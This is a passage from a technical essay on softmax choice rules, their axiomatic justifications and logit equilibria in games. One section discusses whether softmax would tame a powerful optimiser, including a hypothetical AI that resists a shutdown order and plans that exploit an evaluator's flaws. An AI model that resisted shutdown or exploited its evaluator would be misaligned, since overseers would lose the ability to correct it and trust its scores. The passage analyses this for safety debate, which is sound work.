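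As β approaches zero, the value approaches the expected utility. For small positive β, the upper bound on how far the agent's average result falls below the best increases by β/2 times the average variance of the actions it takes.

### Other ways of choosing inexactly

Programmers often use a simpler rule, called epsilon-greedy, to make a learning system try different actions. With probability 1 − ε the system takes the action it rates best, and otherwise it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. The table compares this rule with the other two. The first two columns give the probabilities of the actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, before and after multiplying the utilities by ten. The last column gives the probability of taking the one action worth 1 out of a million, when the rest are worth 0.

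| Rule | Original utilities | Utilities times ten | Good action among a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict maximiser | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Softmax, T = 0.2 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 0.015% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.3 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 70% |

Epsilon-greedy is unaffected by the scale of the utilities and handles a long list of bad options well. But it chooses the worthless action as often as the one worth 0.8, and its choice probabilities jump when a different action becomes the best. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). With all three actions available, the odds between the first two are 8 to 1. Removing the worthless action changes their probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, or odds of 5.7 to 1.

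Probability matching differs from both strict maximisation and thermalising. Suppose a light flashes on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and a correct guess is worth 1. A strict maximiser always guesses left, while a probability matcher guesses left 70% of the time. A thermaliser at T = 0.472 also guesses left 70% of the time, but only by coincidence. If the light flashes on the left 90% of the time, the matcher guesses left 90% of the time and the same thermaliser 84%. If the prize becomes ten times larger, the thermaliser nearly always guesses left, while the matcher's behaviour doesn't change.

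In Thompson sampling, which is related to probability matching, the agent takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. Pitis shows that this need not satisfy IIA. Suppose action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Action a is better in three of them, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3 to 1. Now add an action c that is certainly worth 3. Action c is best when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, which leaves two combinations where a is best and one where b is, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. A thermaliser uses only the expected utilities of a and b, 3.5 and 2, to set the odds between them, so adding c cannot change those odds.

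An action is ε-optimal if its expected utility is within ε of the best. This standard does not specify which ε-optimal action to take, or how often. In their paper on ε-optimality, Braun and Ortega show that a thermaliser meets the standard on average, with ε equal to T ln n when the reference distribution is uniform. They also say that any decision the agent takes at a low enough temperature is within ε of the best, but their proof covers only the average. In the three-action example, T ln n is 0.22, but the agent still takes the worthless action, whose utility is 1 below the best, about once in 200 choices.

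Softmax can still give a good average result if an opponent removes some actions after the agent has fixed its probabilities. The agent rescales the probabilities that remain, and because softmax satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the result is exactly the softmax of the smaller menu. If the opponent removes the action worth 1 at T = 0.2, the agent takes the next best action, worth 0.8, 98% of the time and expects 0.786. A strict maximiser that had put all its probability on the removed action would have no probabilities left to rescale.

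### Whether softmax would tame a powerful optimiser

If large gaps make the two rules nearly identical, replacing one with the other may change little about a very capable agent. People on the forum LessWrong have argued over this. The post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* concerns AI systems that search for the plan that an evaluator scores highest. Such a search can find a plan that exploits a flaw in the evaluator. In a comment, the post's author says that more realistic kinds of thinking, which do not take the maximum over all plans, would avoid the problem.

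One participant in the discussion argued that no useful AI system would strictly maximise. Estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that the highest one mostly reflects noise, and handling the uncertainty properly leads to something more like softmax. On this view, arguments that AI is dangerous are mistaken if they assume strict maximisation. Gavin and Jan make the milder point that the highest estimate is likely to be too high, so spreading resources across options at least keeps some of them on the option that is actually best.

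Another participant asked which of the usual arguments would fail under softmax. If an AI system with a flawed utility function expects far more utility from staying on than from obeying an order to shut down, softmax gives staying on a probability close to 1. Someone replied that softmax removes a different worry, that a maximiser will seek out the evaluator's mistakes, but the questioner could not see why that argument would fail either.

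The shutdown example is right if the utility gap between staying on and shutting down is large compared with the temperature, T. When the gap is 20T, the odds in favour of staying on are about 485 million to 1. A designer could raise T until the system often shut down, but the system would then choose almost at random wherever less was at stake.

Whether softmax protects against an evaluator's mistakes depends on the size of the mistakes and the number of plans. Suppose a million sound plans each score 1, one bad plan wrongly scores more, and T = 0.2. If the bad plan scores 1.5, a strict maximiser always takes it, while a thermaliser takes it about once in 80,000 choices. If it scores 10, its odds against all the sound plans together are about 35 trillion to 1, and softmax offers no protection. The bad plan is as likely to be chosen as all the sound plans together when its extra score is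 T ln n, or about 2.76. Below that, the thermaliser usually avoids the bad plan, but it would be just as likely to miss a plan that really was better by the same amount.

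## Arguments for the exponential form and the entropy term

Softmax maximises free utility, but that alone is not a reason to use it. As Ortega and Lee note in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, for any way of choosing, we can construct an objective that it maximises. An argument for softmax therefore needs premises that don't already contain the exponential or the entropy. Psychologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have proposed several such arguments. Some justify only the choice probabilities, while others also give a reason to count T times the entropy as part of what the agent gets.

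### Consistent odds

IIA (Luce's axiom) implies only that each action has a strength and that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its strength. To connect strength with utility, Pitis also assumes that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the difference between their utilities. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the level of a single utility should not matter.

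Write ψ(d) for the odds of an action over another that is worse by d. Suppose a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

The equation ψ(d + e) = ψ(d)ψ(e) is the multiplicative form of Cauchy's functional equation. Here ψ(d) is the odds of choosing one action over another when its utility is higher by d. The equation implies that ψ(nd) = ψ(d)ⁿ for any positive whole number n. If a difference of 1 gives odds of k, then a difference of 1/n gives the nth root of k, and a difference of m/n gives k to the power m/n. If better actions are always likelier, ψ is increasing, so its values at fractions determine its values at all other numbers. Therefore ψ(d) = kᵈ for every d, which is exp(d/T) with T = 1/ln k.

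The argument needs at least three actions. A rule that favours the better of two actions by odds of 1 + d to 1, where d is the difference in their values, works for any single pair. For three actions worth 2, 1 and 0, the rule gives odds of 2 to 1 between neighbours, which implies 4 to 1 between the best and the worst. But the rule gives 3 to 1 for that pair, so no set of probabilities satisfies all three requirements.

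One can accept the algebra and still question the premise that the odds depend only on differences in utility, because the unit of utility is as arbitrary as its zero point. If doubling every utility also had to leave the odds unchanged, then ψ(2d) = ψ(d). Together with ψ(2d) = ψ(d)², this gives ψ(d) = 1, so the agent would choose evenly among its actions whatever their utilities. A rule of this kind that responds to utility therefore cannot ignore both the zero point and the unit.

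The better-known objection, which Debreu raised in 1960, is that IIA gives implausible choice probabilities when a menu contains duplicates, such as red and blue buses. Pitis accepts this and treats IIA as a condition to check for each application. A designer can fix two actions and ask whether the log-odds between them should change as other actions are added or removed. If they should not, IIA is useful in practice because the designer can change the menu without recalibrating the rest of it. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) instead changes the rule, applying Luce's idea to the attributes of options rather than to the options themselves. It proves that the resulting rules are essentially the same as those of agents who maximise a randomly varying utility.

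### Hidden noise

An agent can look like a thermaliser while strictly maximising something an observer cannot see. This happens if, on each occasion, the agent adds a fresh random error to each action's utility and takes the action with the highest total. The errors must be independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, in which an error is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/T)).

Write w(a) for exp(u(a)/T). The total for action a is then at most x with probability exp(−w(a) exp(−x/T)). Now replace each total x by y = exp(−x/T), which falls as x rises, so that the action with the highest total has the lowest y. The value of y for action a exceeds any given level y with probability exp(−w(a)y). A clock that rings at random at a constant rate w(a) has exactly this distribution of waiting times. Action a therefore wins if its clock rings before all the others. The probability of this is the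 integral, over all times y, of the density of its own ring, w(a) exp(−w(a)y), times the probability that every other clock is still silent, exp(−(Z − w(a))y):

∫ w(a) exp(−Zy) dy = w(a)/Z.

This is the softmax probability.

*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) credits Holman and Marley with showing that adding independent, identically distributed Gumbel errors to the actions' utilities produces softmax. McFadden and Yellott later proved the converse, that when there are at least three actions and the errors are independent and identically distributed, only Gumbel errors produce softmax.

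The converse also shows a weakness in the argument, because the exponential form comes from the assumed distribution of the errors. Matějka and McKay write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should have this distribution. Other distributions break IIA. For example, suppose the errors are uniform between 0 and 1, action a is worth 0.5 and action b is worth 0. Action b wins only if its error exceeds a's by more than 0.5, which has probability 1/8, so the odds are 7 to 1 for a. With a third action c, also worth 0.5, action b wins with probability 1/24 and action a with probability 23/48, so the odds of a over b rise to 11.5 to 1.

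Gumbel errors can be partly justified because the largest of many independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution for a wide class of starting distributions, including the normal. If an agent's estimate for each action is the highest of many noisy evaluations, we should expect its errors to be roughly Gumbel. Pitis mentions this argument, but adds that for an agent making a series of decisions, it would take further work to justify the noise and follow it from one decision to the next. The argument also doesn't justify assuming that errors are independent across actions. Two buses that differ only in colour share nearly all their hidden errors. If they share all of them, the buses always tie, and a car of equal worth keeps half the probability.

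In the noise model, the entropy term is the average error of the chosen action, provided the errors are shifted to average zero across all draws. Before that shift, the highest total is at most x with probability exp(−Z exp(−x/T)), which is the errors' Gumbel distribution shifted up by T ln Z. After it, the expected total of the chosen action is exactly the soft maximum. For the three actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0 at T = 0.2, the soft maximum is 1.064. The chosen action's value contributes 0.942 on average, and its error contributes 0.122, which is T times the entropy. This average error is positive because the agent tends to pick actions whose errors raise their totals.

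Whether the agent receives that 0.122 depends on what the errors are. If they are mistakes of perception, the agent overestimates its choice by 0.122 and gets only 0.942. If they are passing tastes that the observer cannot see, it gets 1.064. The choices are the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from them which is true.

### The cost of deliberation

Ortega and Braun picture a decision as a gradual narrowing of possibilities, and assume three things about what it costs to narrow a set B down to a part of it, A:

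- The cost depends only on the probability of A given B.
- The costs of successive stages add up.
- It costs more to reach a less likely part.

The cost of narrowing to a part with probability p is written f(p). A stage with probability p followed by one with probability q reaches a part with probability pq, and the costs of the two stages add, so f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). This is Cauchy's equation again, in its logarithmic form, and its only decreasing solutions are f(p) = −T ln p for some positive T. The proof in Ortega and Braun follows Shannon's proof for entropy. It derives f(pⁿ) = n f(p) and then places the powers of one probability between successive powers of another.

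The penalty for picking one of eight equally likely actions is therefore T ln 8, whether the agent picks in one step or halves the options three times, with a penalty of T ln 2 each time. More generally, the penalty for changing a default distribution q into a distribution p is T times the KL divergence of p from q. An agent that maximises its expected utility minus this penalty will choose by softmax, weighted by q.

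Ortega and Lee assume that the agent doesn't consider its own costs. It tries to maximise expected utility but runs out of resources, so to an outside observer it behaves as if it maximised free utility. This assumption avoids a regress in which the agent would also have to spend effort working out how much effort to spend.

The weakest premise is that the cost of a step depends only on a probability. A knockout tournament among eight options takes four comparisons to reduce them to four, two more to reduce them to two, and one to pick the winner, yet the axioms assign the same cost to all three halvings. They also assign the same cost to discarding four obvious blunders as to discarding four options nearly as good as the rest, though the second is usually harder.

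Ortega and Braun had earlier applied similar axioms to utility itself. They assumed that gains in utility add up and that a more probable event is more desirable, which makes utility T ln p plus a constant. The second assumption is strong, because it makes the event "the agent takes one of the two best actions" more desirable than the less probable event "the agent takes the best action". Anyone who doubts that an inferior option makes a menu more valuable will reject the axiom for the same reason. The axioms avoid this problem if they are about effort instead, because a broad set is easier to reach than a narrow one.

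### Other costs

Suppose we grant that an agent pays for concentrating its choice. It could still pay according to some other formula. Fudenberg and colleagues study agents that maximise Σ [p(a) u(a) − c(p(a))] for a convex function c. With c(p) = T p ln p, this is free utility. They mention a logarithmic cost, which Harsanyi used in game theory, and a quadratic cost, which is implicit in work by Rosenthal. For comparison, we can set the size of each cost so that the best of the three actions has a probability of 0.73:

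| Cost c(p) | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0.8 | Action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 p ln p (softmax) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| −0.0616 ln p | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.22 p² | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

At the maximum, u(a) − c′(p(a)) is the same for every action with positive probability. Under the logarithmic cost, an action's probability is therefore inversely proportional to the gap between its utility and a common level above the best action's utility. Under the quadratic cost, probability is linear in utility until it reaches zero. From this one menu, an observer could hardly tell the quadratic rule from softmax. But if a second action worth 1 replaces the worthless one, the quadratic rule changes the odds between the original best action and the one worth 0.8 from 2.7:1 to 16:1, while softmax leaves them at 2.7:1.

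IIA distinguishes entropy from the other convex costs. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the general model is equivalent to a weaker condition, Ordinal IIA, as long as every action has positive probability and the data include all menus of two and three actions. Ordinal IIA holds when some fixed increasing function can be applied to the choice probabilities so that the ratio between any two actions is the same in every menu containing both. Softmax is the case in which the untransformed probabilities have this property. Pitis illustrates this with the Tsallis family, a set of measures of spread that includes ordinary entropy. He fixed two actions at utilities of 1 and 0 and drew the utilities of the others at random 500 times. The odds between the fixed pair stayed constant only under ordinary entropy.

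This makes the argument from deliberation costs less independent than it looks. Its axioms lead to entropy without assuming IIA, but they do so by assigning the same cost to every halving of the possibilities. Under the quadratic cost, each halving costs twice as much as the one before. Someone with no view about what a halving should cost must still rely on IIA to justify entropy, and so faces the problem with duplicates.

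### Rational inattention

Matějka and McKay start from an agent that has prior beliefs about the payoffs of its actions but doesn't know them. Before choosing, it can ask any questions it likes, but doing so reduces its utility by T times the information it expects to gain, measured by the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. It then always takes the action with the highest expected payoff given what it has learned. Its behaviour is random only because it stops before learning everything.

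The main result is that, when the true payoffs are v(a), the agent takes action a with probability proportional to q(a) exp(v(a)/T), where q(a) is how often it takes a on average over all the payoffs it considered possible. This is softmax with a reference distribution that follows from the agent's beliefs and the price of information, so nobody has to supply it. If the agent has no prior reason to tell the actions apart, q is uniform and the rule is plain softmax.

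Suppose one of two equally likely doors hides a prize worth 1, and T = 0.2. The agent does best by acquiring enough information to pick the right door 99.3% of the time. Deducting 0.131 for the information leaves an average payoff of 0.863, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The model deals with duplicates correctly. If the agent knows in advance that two buses are equally good, the second is of no use to it, and it is as likely to choose one of the two as it was to choose the single bus. Unlike any model of hidden noise, the model also allows a new action to make an existing one more likely. The new action can make it worthwhile to investigate, and what the agent learns may favour the existing one.

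The exponential form still depends on the information cost that the model assumes. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given prior, other information costs can reproduce any model that adds random errors to utilities. The model also does not apply to an agent that already knows the expected utility of each of its actions, because such an agent has nothing to investigate and would take the best action.

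### An observer's forecast

Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, derives softmax from the viewpoint of someone watching a game. Suppose the observer knows the utility of each of a player's actions and the player's expected utility, but not how the player chooses. Many distributions over the actions fit these facts. By the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should pick the one with the highest entropy, since any other would add information that the observer doesn't have. As shown earlier, softmax has the highest entropy for a given expected utility, so the observer should forecast softmax.

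In this argument the known average determines the temperature. For actions worth 1, 0.8 and 0, an average of 0.942 gives T = 0.2. Choosing each action with equal probability would give an average of 0.6, so if the known average is 0.6, the forecast is equal probabilities. An average below 0.6 gives a negative temperature, as if the player preferred worse outcomes.

The forecast can be reasonable and still be quite wrong about the player. A player might always take the second action, perhaps out of habit. An observer who knows only that the player's average utility is 0.8 will forecast softmax at a temperature of about 0.72, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12. The player's choices have zero entropy, so the entropy in the forecast measures what the observer doesn't know.

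Wolpert considers an observer who knows every player's average payoff but none of their strategies. The most noncommittal forecast then makes each player's probabilities depend on how its actions affect the others' payoffs, so a selfish player would look partly concerned for everyone else. Wolpert attributes this apparent concern to the observer's knowledge, which covers all the players equally. If the observer instead knows one player's average payoff and the strategies of all the others, the forecast for the same player is the ordinary softmax of its own expected payoffs.

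Any conclusion about the player requires an assumption about it. Wolpert also considers an observer who knows the entropy of the player's strategy and assumes that the player does as well as it can within that limit. The formula is the same, but the argument now assumes that the player tries to do well and that something keeps it from choosing more precisely.

### An imagined adversary

Ortega and Lee turn the penalised objective into a game. The agent announces its choice probabilities p, and an opponent then subtracts a cost C(a) from the payoff of each action. To do so, the opponent has to pay a penalty that grows exponentially with the cost. If we scale the game so that the constants cancel, the agent receives

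Σ p(a)(u(a) − C(a)) + T Σ q(a)(exp(C(a)/T) − 1).

The opponent chooses the costs C(a) to minimise the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to C(a) to zero gives C(a) = T ln(p(a)/q(a)), so the opponent imposes a positive cost on every action that the agent takes more often than under the default q. The penalties then sum to zero, leaving expected utility minus T times the KL divergence of p from q. The agent therefore does best to announce the softmax distribution weighted by q.

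With an even default and T = 0.2, the opponent subtracts 0.156 from the action worth 1, adds 0.044 to the action worth 0.8, and adds 0.844 to the action worth 0. Every action then yields 0.844, so the agent is indifferent between them, as each player is at the equilibrium of matching pennies. If the agent had announced that it would always take the best action, the opponent would have subtracted 0.220 from that action, leaving 0.780.

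Most decisions involve no such opponent, and the exponential in the answer comes from the exponential in the penalty. Ortega and Lee show that other penalties correspond to other opponents. Leaving out the information cost gives an opponent that cannot change the payoffs, and a quadratic penalty gives the rule that investors use to trade returns against risk. Fudenberg and colleagues interpret their whole class of convex costs similarly, as describing an agent that is unsure of its true utility and guards against a malevolent Nature. The construction explains why randomising can be sensible when being predictable is harmful, but choosing softmax in particular would require knowing the opponent's penalty for interfering.

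### The value of being able to choose

Pitis tries to justify the rule and the entropy term together. To avoid the conflict with the independence axiom, he confines that axiom to gambles between fixed plans, where the environment supplies all the randomness. For the agent's own choice from a menu he introduces four conditions:

- Policy IIA: the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their utilities.
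- Policy monotonicity: a better action always has a strictly higher probability.
- Value monotonicity: improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.
- Value IIA: the probability of taking an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it, and the same function connects the two in every menu.

Policy IIA and policy monotonicity give softmax, by the argument from consistent odds. The other two conditions then determine what a menu is worth. Write f(p) for the value that a menu loses when the agent loses an action of probability p. A menu of two actions is worth u(1) + f(p₂) if we build it up from the first, and u(2) + f(p₁) if we build it up from the second. Since softmax makes u(1) − u(2) equal to T ln(p₁/p₂), this gives

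f(p₁) − f(p₂) = T ln(p₁/p₂).

With three actions, we can start from action 1 and add action 2 and then action 3, or add them in the opposite order. Before action 3 arrives, action 2 has a probability of p₂/(1 − p₃), so the two orders agree only if

f(p₂/(1 − p₃)) + f(p₃) = f(p₃/(1 − p₂)) + f(p₂).

The function f(p) = −T ln(1 − p) satisfies both equations. To show that no other function does, Pitis considers the difference h between this function and any other solution. The two-action equation gives h(p) = h(1 − p), and h also satisfies the three-action equation. Monotonicity makes h continuous, and h(0) = 0. Suppose h had a positive maximum M at some probability r. Substituting p₃ = r and p₂ = r(1 − r) into the three-action equation makes the left side 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M, and one of them is h(r(1 − r)). Repeating this step gives probabilities that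 shrink towards zero at which h still equals M, which contradicts continuity and h(0) = 0. So h has no positive maximum, and the same reasoning rules out a negative minimum.

Adding the actions one at a time then gives the whole menu a value of u(1) − T ln p₁. This is the soft maximum, which equals expected utility plus T times entropy. Pitis extends the result to sequential decisions through the soft Bellman equation.

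Both halves of the proof require three actions. With two, the order of building up a menu adds no constraint, and at T = 0.2 one could add 0.1p(1 − p) to f without violating any condition. Policy IIA is also too weak to force softmax with only two actions. As Pitis notes, this matters for training language models on human preferences, where people usually compare two answers at a time.

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and says that much of the argument depends on it. For example, at T = 0.2, one menu might contain two doors worth 1 each, and another might contain one action worth 1 and 148 worth 0. The agent chooses each door in the first menu, and the good action in the second, about half the time. Value IIA therefore requires that losing one of the doors be as bad as losing the only good action, and by the formula each loss is T ln 2, or 0.139. Yet losing a door leaves the agent's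 expected utility unchanged, while losing the good action reduces it from 0.5 to 0. The two losses are equal only because the soft maximum of 148 worthless actions is 0.999.

Pitis defends the condition as a matter of coherence. Both removals double the probabilities of everything that remains, so they affect the agent's choice in the same way, and he requires the same of their effect on its value. But one menu still has an excellent option and the other has nothing useful left, so an agent that cares about what it ends up with has reason to treat the removals differently. Pitis also offers two substitutes for Value IIA. One is that a small improvement in an action raises the menu's value by the improvement times the action's probability. The other is that the menu's value is the maximum of expected utility minus a sum of separate costs, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues. Given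 the remaining assumptions, each substitute leads to the same formula, so the example is a problem for both.

Other ways of valuing the menu fail Value IIA. If the agent values a menu by expected utility, removing one of several equally good actions never lowers the menu's value, whether the action's probability was a half or a tenth. The soft maximum minus T ln n, which measures value against an even default, fails for the same reason. A strict maximiser satisfies Value IIA as long as there are no ties, but policy monotonicity excludes it because it gives the second-best and third-best actions the same probability of zero. The theorem therefore gives a strict maximiser no reason to change unless it already accepts that two actions it never intends to take should have different probabilities.

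Another premise is that choosing has value in its own right. Pitis argues that an agent which makes its own selection can still adapt, whereas an agent facing a lottery cannot, and he concedes that the axioms take this value for granted. His argument is good if the agent may learn something before it acts, but it is hard to see how flexibility would help in a single decision with nothing left to learn. The entropy bonus seems exactly right in the Gumbel model, where the agent discovers independent Gumbel additions to its utilities just before choosing, because the soft maximum is then the utility it can expect to get. Pitis mentions a derivation along these lines as a possible next step, since a full account should explain the size of the bonus as well as its form.

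### Describing, prescribing and forecasting

These arguments concern different questions, so their support can't simply be added together. Three describe a process that makes an agent choose at random, and evidence about that process could refute them. Others are about what a designer should build, and they depend on their premises about what is reasonable. The maximum-entropy argument is about what an observer should expect, and it no longer supports that expectation once the observer knows more.

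| Argument | What it does | Does it give the agent a reason to value entropy? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent odds | Describes people for Luce, prescribes for Pitis | No, it covers only choices |
| Hidden noise | Describes | Only if the noise is part of what the agent wants |
| Cost of deliberation | Describes; Ortega and Braun also use it to prescribe | Only as effort saved |
| Rational inattention | Describes | Only as information it need not buy |
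| Maximum entropy | Forecasts | No |
| Imagined adversary | Prescribes if the opponent is real | Only as protection |
| Value of choosing | Prescribes | Yes, if choice has value in itself |

Pitis's theorem is the only one of these arguments that requires the agent to value a menu by its free utility even when there are no errors, costs or opponents. A designer who wants softmax behaviour doesn't have to accept this requirement, since an agent can choose by softmax and still value its menus by expected utility.

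## Equilibrium between players who choose this way

A thermaliser with a fixed menu can take the expected utilities of its actions as given. In a game, those utilities depend on what the other players do, and if the others are thermalisers too, what they do depends on its own probabilities. In a logit equilibrium, all these choices fit together. Write uᵢ(a) for player i's expected utility from action a, averaged over the mixed strategies of the others. A set of mixed strategies is a logit equilibrium if every player i takes each of its actions a with probability

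pᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a)/Tᵢ) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ makes player i's probabilities add up to 1. The players may have different temperatures. For a single agent the softmax rule gives the answer directly, but here each player's probabilities enter the utilities in everyone else's equation, so we have to solve all the equations together.

Because only softmax maximises free utility, a logit equilibrium can also be defined as a set of strategies in which no player could raise its own free utility by changing its strategy alone.

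*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the general idea, in which players choose according to relative expected utility and assume that the others do the same. Different distributions of the players' errors give different equilibria, and the logit equilibrium is the softmax case. According to *Hysteresis effects of changing the parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2012), the first derivations assumed that players strictly maximise utility but are unsure of one another's utilities. This applies the hidden-noise argument to games and leads to the same equations.

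Wolpert and colleagues extend the single-agent case to games by replacing a player's opponents with a machine that draws actions with the same probabilities. They assume that a player who cares only about expected utility would choose the same way against the machine as against the people. Kosoy sees an advantage in this, because the agent can treat the other players as part of its environment and needs no separate theory of games.

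### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c. Defecting is better by 1 + c. When both players have the same temperature, the equilibrium probability of cooperating satisfies

c = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + c)/T)).

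This equation has no neat solution, but we can solve it by repeated substitution. At T = 1, putting c = 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.182. Putting each result back in gives 0.235, then 0.225, and the values settle at 0.227.

| Temperature | Probability of cooperating | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.23 | 1.63 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| T = 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
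| Strict maximisers | 0 | 1 |

Two high-temperature players earn more than two strict maximisers because each benefits when the other cooperates, though neither values cooperation itself. At T = 1, a player that switched to always defecting would raise its expected payoff from 1.63 to 1.91 if the other player didn't react.

In this game, a thermaliser also cooperates less the more its opponent cooperates, because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. At T = 1, it cooperates with probability 0.27 against an opponent that always defects and 0.12 against one that always cooperates.

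### Why an equilibrium always exists

The substitution converged in this game, but it may not converge in others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that an equilibrium exists either way. The theorem is that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The set of all combinations of mixed strategies, one for each player, is closed and bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It is convex because an average of two mixed strategies is a mixed strategy. The reply map sends each combination to the one in which every player gives its softmax reply to the others. This map is continuous because expected utilities are sums of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, the exponential function is continuous, and the divisor Zᵢ is always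 positive. The reply map therefore has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and any such point is a logit equilibrium.

The proof covers any finite number of players with finitely many actions, at any positive temperatures. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can see the equilibrium on a graph. At T = 1, the reply falls smoothly from 0.27 to 0.12 as c rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal c at some point.

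The same argument fails for strict maximisers because their replies can jump from one action to another. Also, when two actions tie for best, every mixture of them is a best reply. Proofs that work directly with best replies use Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued functions.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

An asymmetric version of matching pennies shows how this difference affects play. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets 9 at (Top, Left), 1 at (Bottom, Right) and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 at (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) and 0 otherwise. McKelvey and Palfrey examined a game of this kind. *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial for the software package Gambit, traces it to experiments that Ochs published in 1995.

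Row plays Top with probability p, and Column plays Left with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 9q from Top and 1 − q from Bottom. If Row is a strict maximiser, it always plays Top when q is above 0.1 and Bottom when q is below 0.1. At 0.1 it is indifferent between all mixtures. Column is indifferent when p = 0.5, so the Nash equilibrium is p = 0.5 and q = 0.1.

Row's Nash probability depends only on Column's payoffs, because Row's mixture must keep Column indifferent. Raising Row's prize at (Top, Left) from 1 to 9 therefore makes Column play Left less often and leaves Row's play unchanged. As in ordinary matching pennies, both players are indifferent at equilibrium, so neither has a reason to choose its equilibrium mixture. Breaking ties with a fair coin would produce the equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies but not here, because Column must play Left with probability 0.1 and Right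 with probability 0.9.

For thermalisers at T = 1, the log-odds equal the utility gaps, which gives two equations:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 10q − 1

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 1 − 2p.

Their solution is p = 0.894 and q = 0.313.

| Players | Row's top prize | Top | Left | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict maximisers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strict maximisers | 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
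| Thermalisers, T = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thermalisers, T = 1 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 2.59 | 0.65 |

Row's larger prize now changes Row's own play. Column still plays Left less often when the prize is larger, but far more often than a strict maximiser would, because Column's payoffs are small compared with the temperature. Each player gains from the other's imprecision, since Column gives Row the prize of 9 more often, and Row plays Top so often that Column can earn more by playing Right.

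Row's mixture also gives it strictly more free utility than any alternative. Always playing Top would lower Row's free utility by 0.11, and playing Top half the time would lower it by 0.48. A strict maximiser at the Nash equilibrium would lose no expected utility by making the same changes.

### When there is only one equilibrium

Brouwer's theorem doesn't establish how many equilibria a game has. At a high enough temperature there is only one, because players react too weakly to one another to sustain a second.

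Let the distance between two mixed strategies be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of actions. Let M be the most that an opponent can change the utility gap between two of a player's actions by switching actions. In the prisoner's dilemma M is 1, since the gap is 2 when the opponent cooperates and 1 when it defects. If an opponent's strategy moves by a distance d, no utility gap changes by more than Md.

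The limit of 1/(4T) on how fast an action's probability responds to its utility also applies to the probability of a set of actions when utility gaps change. The player's reply therefore moves by at most Md/(4T). With n players, the effects of n − 1 opponents add up, so if no strategy moves by more than d, no reply moves by more than (n − 1)Md/(4T). When

T > (n − 1)M/4,

the reply map is a contraction, which means that it always brings two combinations of strategies closer together by at least some fixed factor. Two different equilibria could not both exist, because the map would leave each in place and so leave the distance between them unchanged. Repeated replies also lead to the single equilibrium from any starting point.

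This condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, it holds only when T is above 0.25, but the reply changes by at most 0.224 times the change in c at any temperature, so there is always exactly one equilibrium. At low temperatures, the players cooperate too rarely for small changes in the opponent's play to affect their reply much.

In matching pennies with unequal prizes, M is 10 for Row and the condition requires T above 2.5. But the game has only one equilibrium at every temperature, because Row plays Top more often as Left becomes more likely, while Column plays Left less often as Top becomes more likely. If Column replies to Row's probability p of playing Top, and Row then replies to Column, Row's new probability of Top falls as p rises, so it can equal p only once. In coordination games, where each player wants to match the other, the replies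 reinforce each other and there can be several equilibria at low temperatures.

When a game has several equilibria, a temporary change can have a permanent effect. Wolpert and colleagues treat a player's temperature as a tax rate. A tax that takes half of a player's utility halves the differences in utility between the player's options, which affects the player's choices in the same way as doubling the temperature. In their example, gradually imposing a separate tax on each player and then gradually removing it moves the players from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for all of them. The tax rates can be changed in small steps that each raise every player's expected utility, so all the players would agree to them.

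Two-player zero-sum games have a single logit equilibrium at every positive temperature, however many actions the players have. Let A(p, q) be Row's expected payoff, so that Column's is −A(p, q), where p and q now stand for whole mixed strategies. Define

L(p, q) = A(p, q) + T₁H(p) − T₂H(q).

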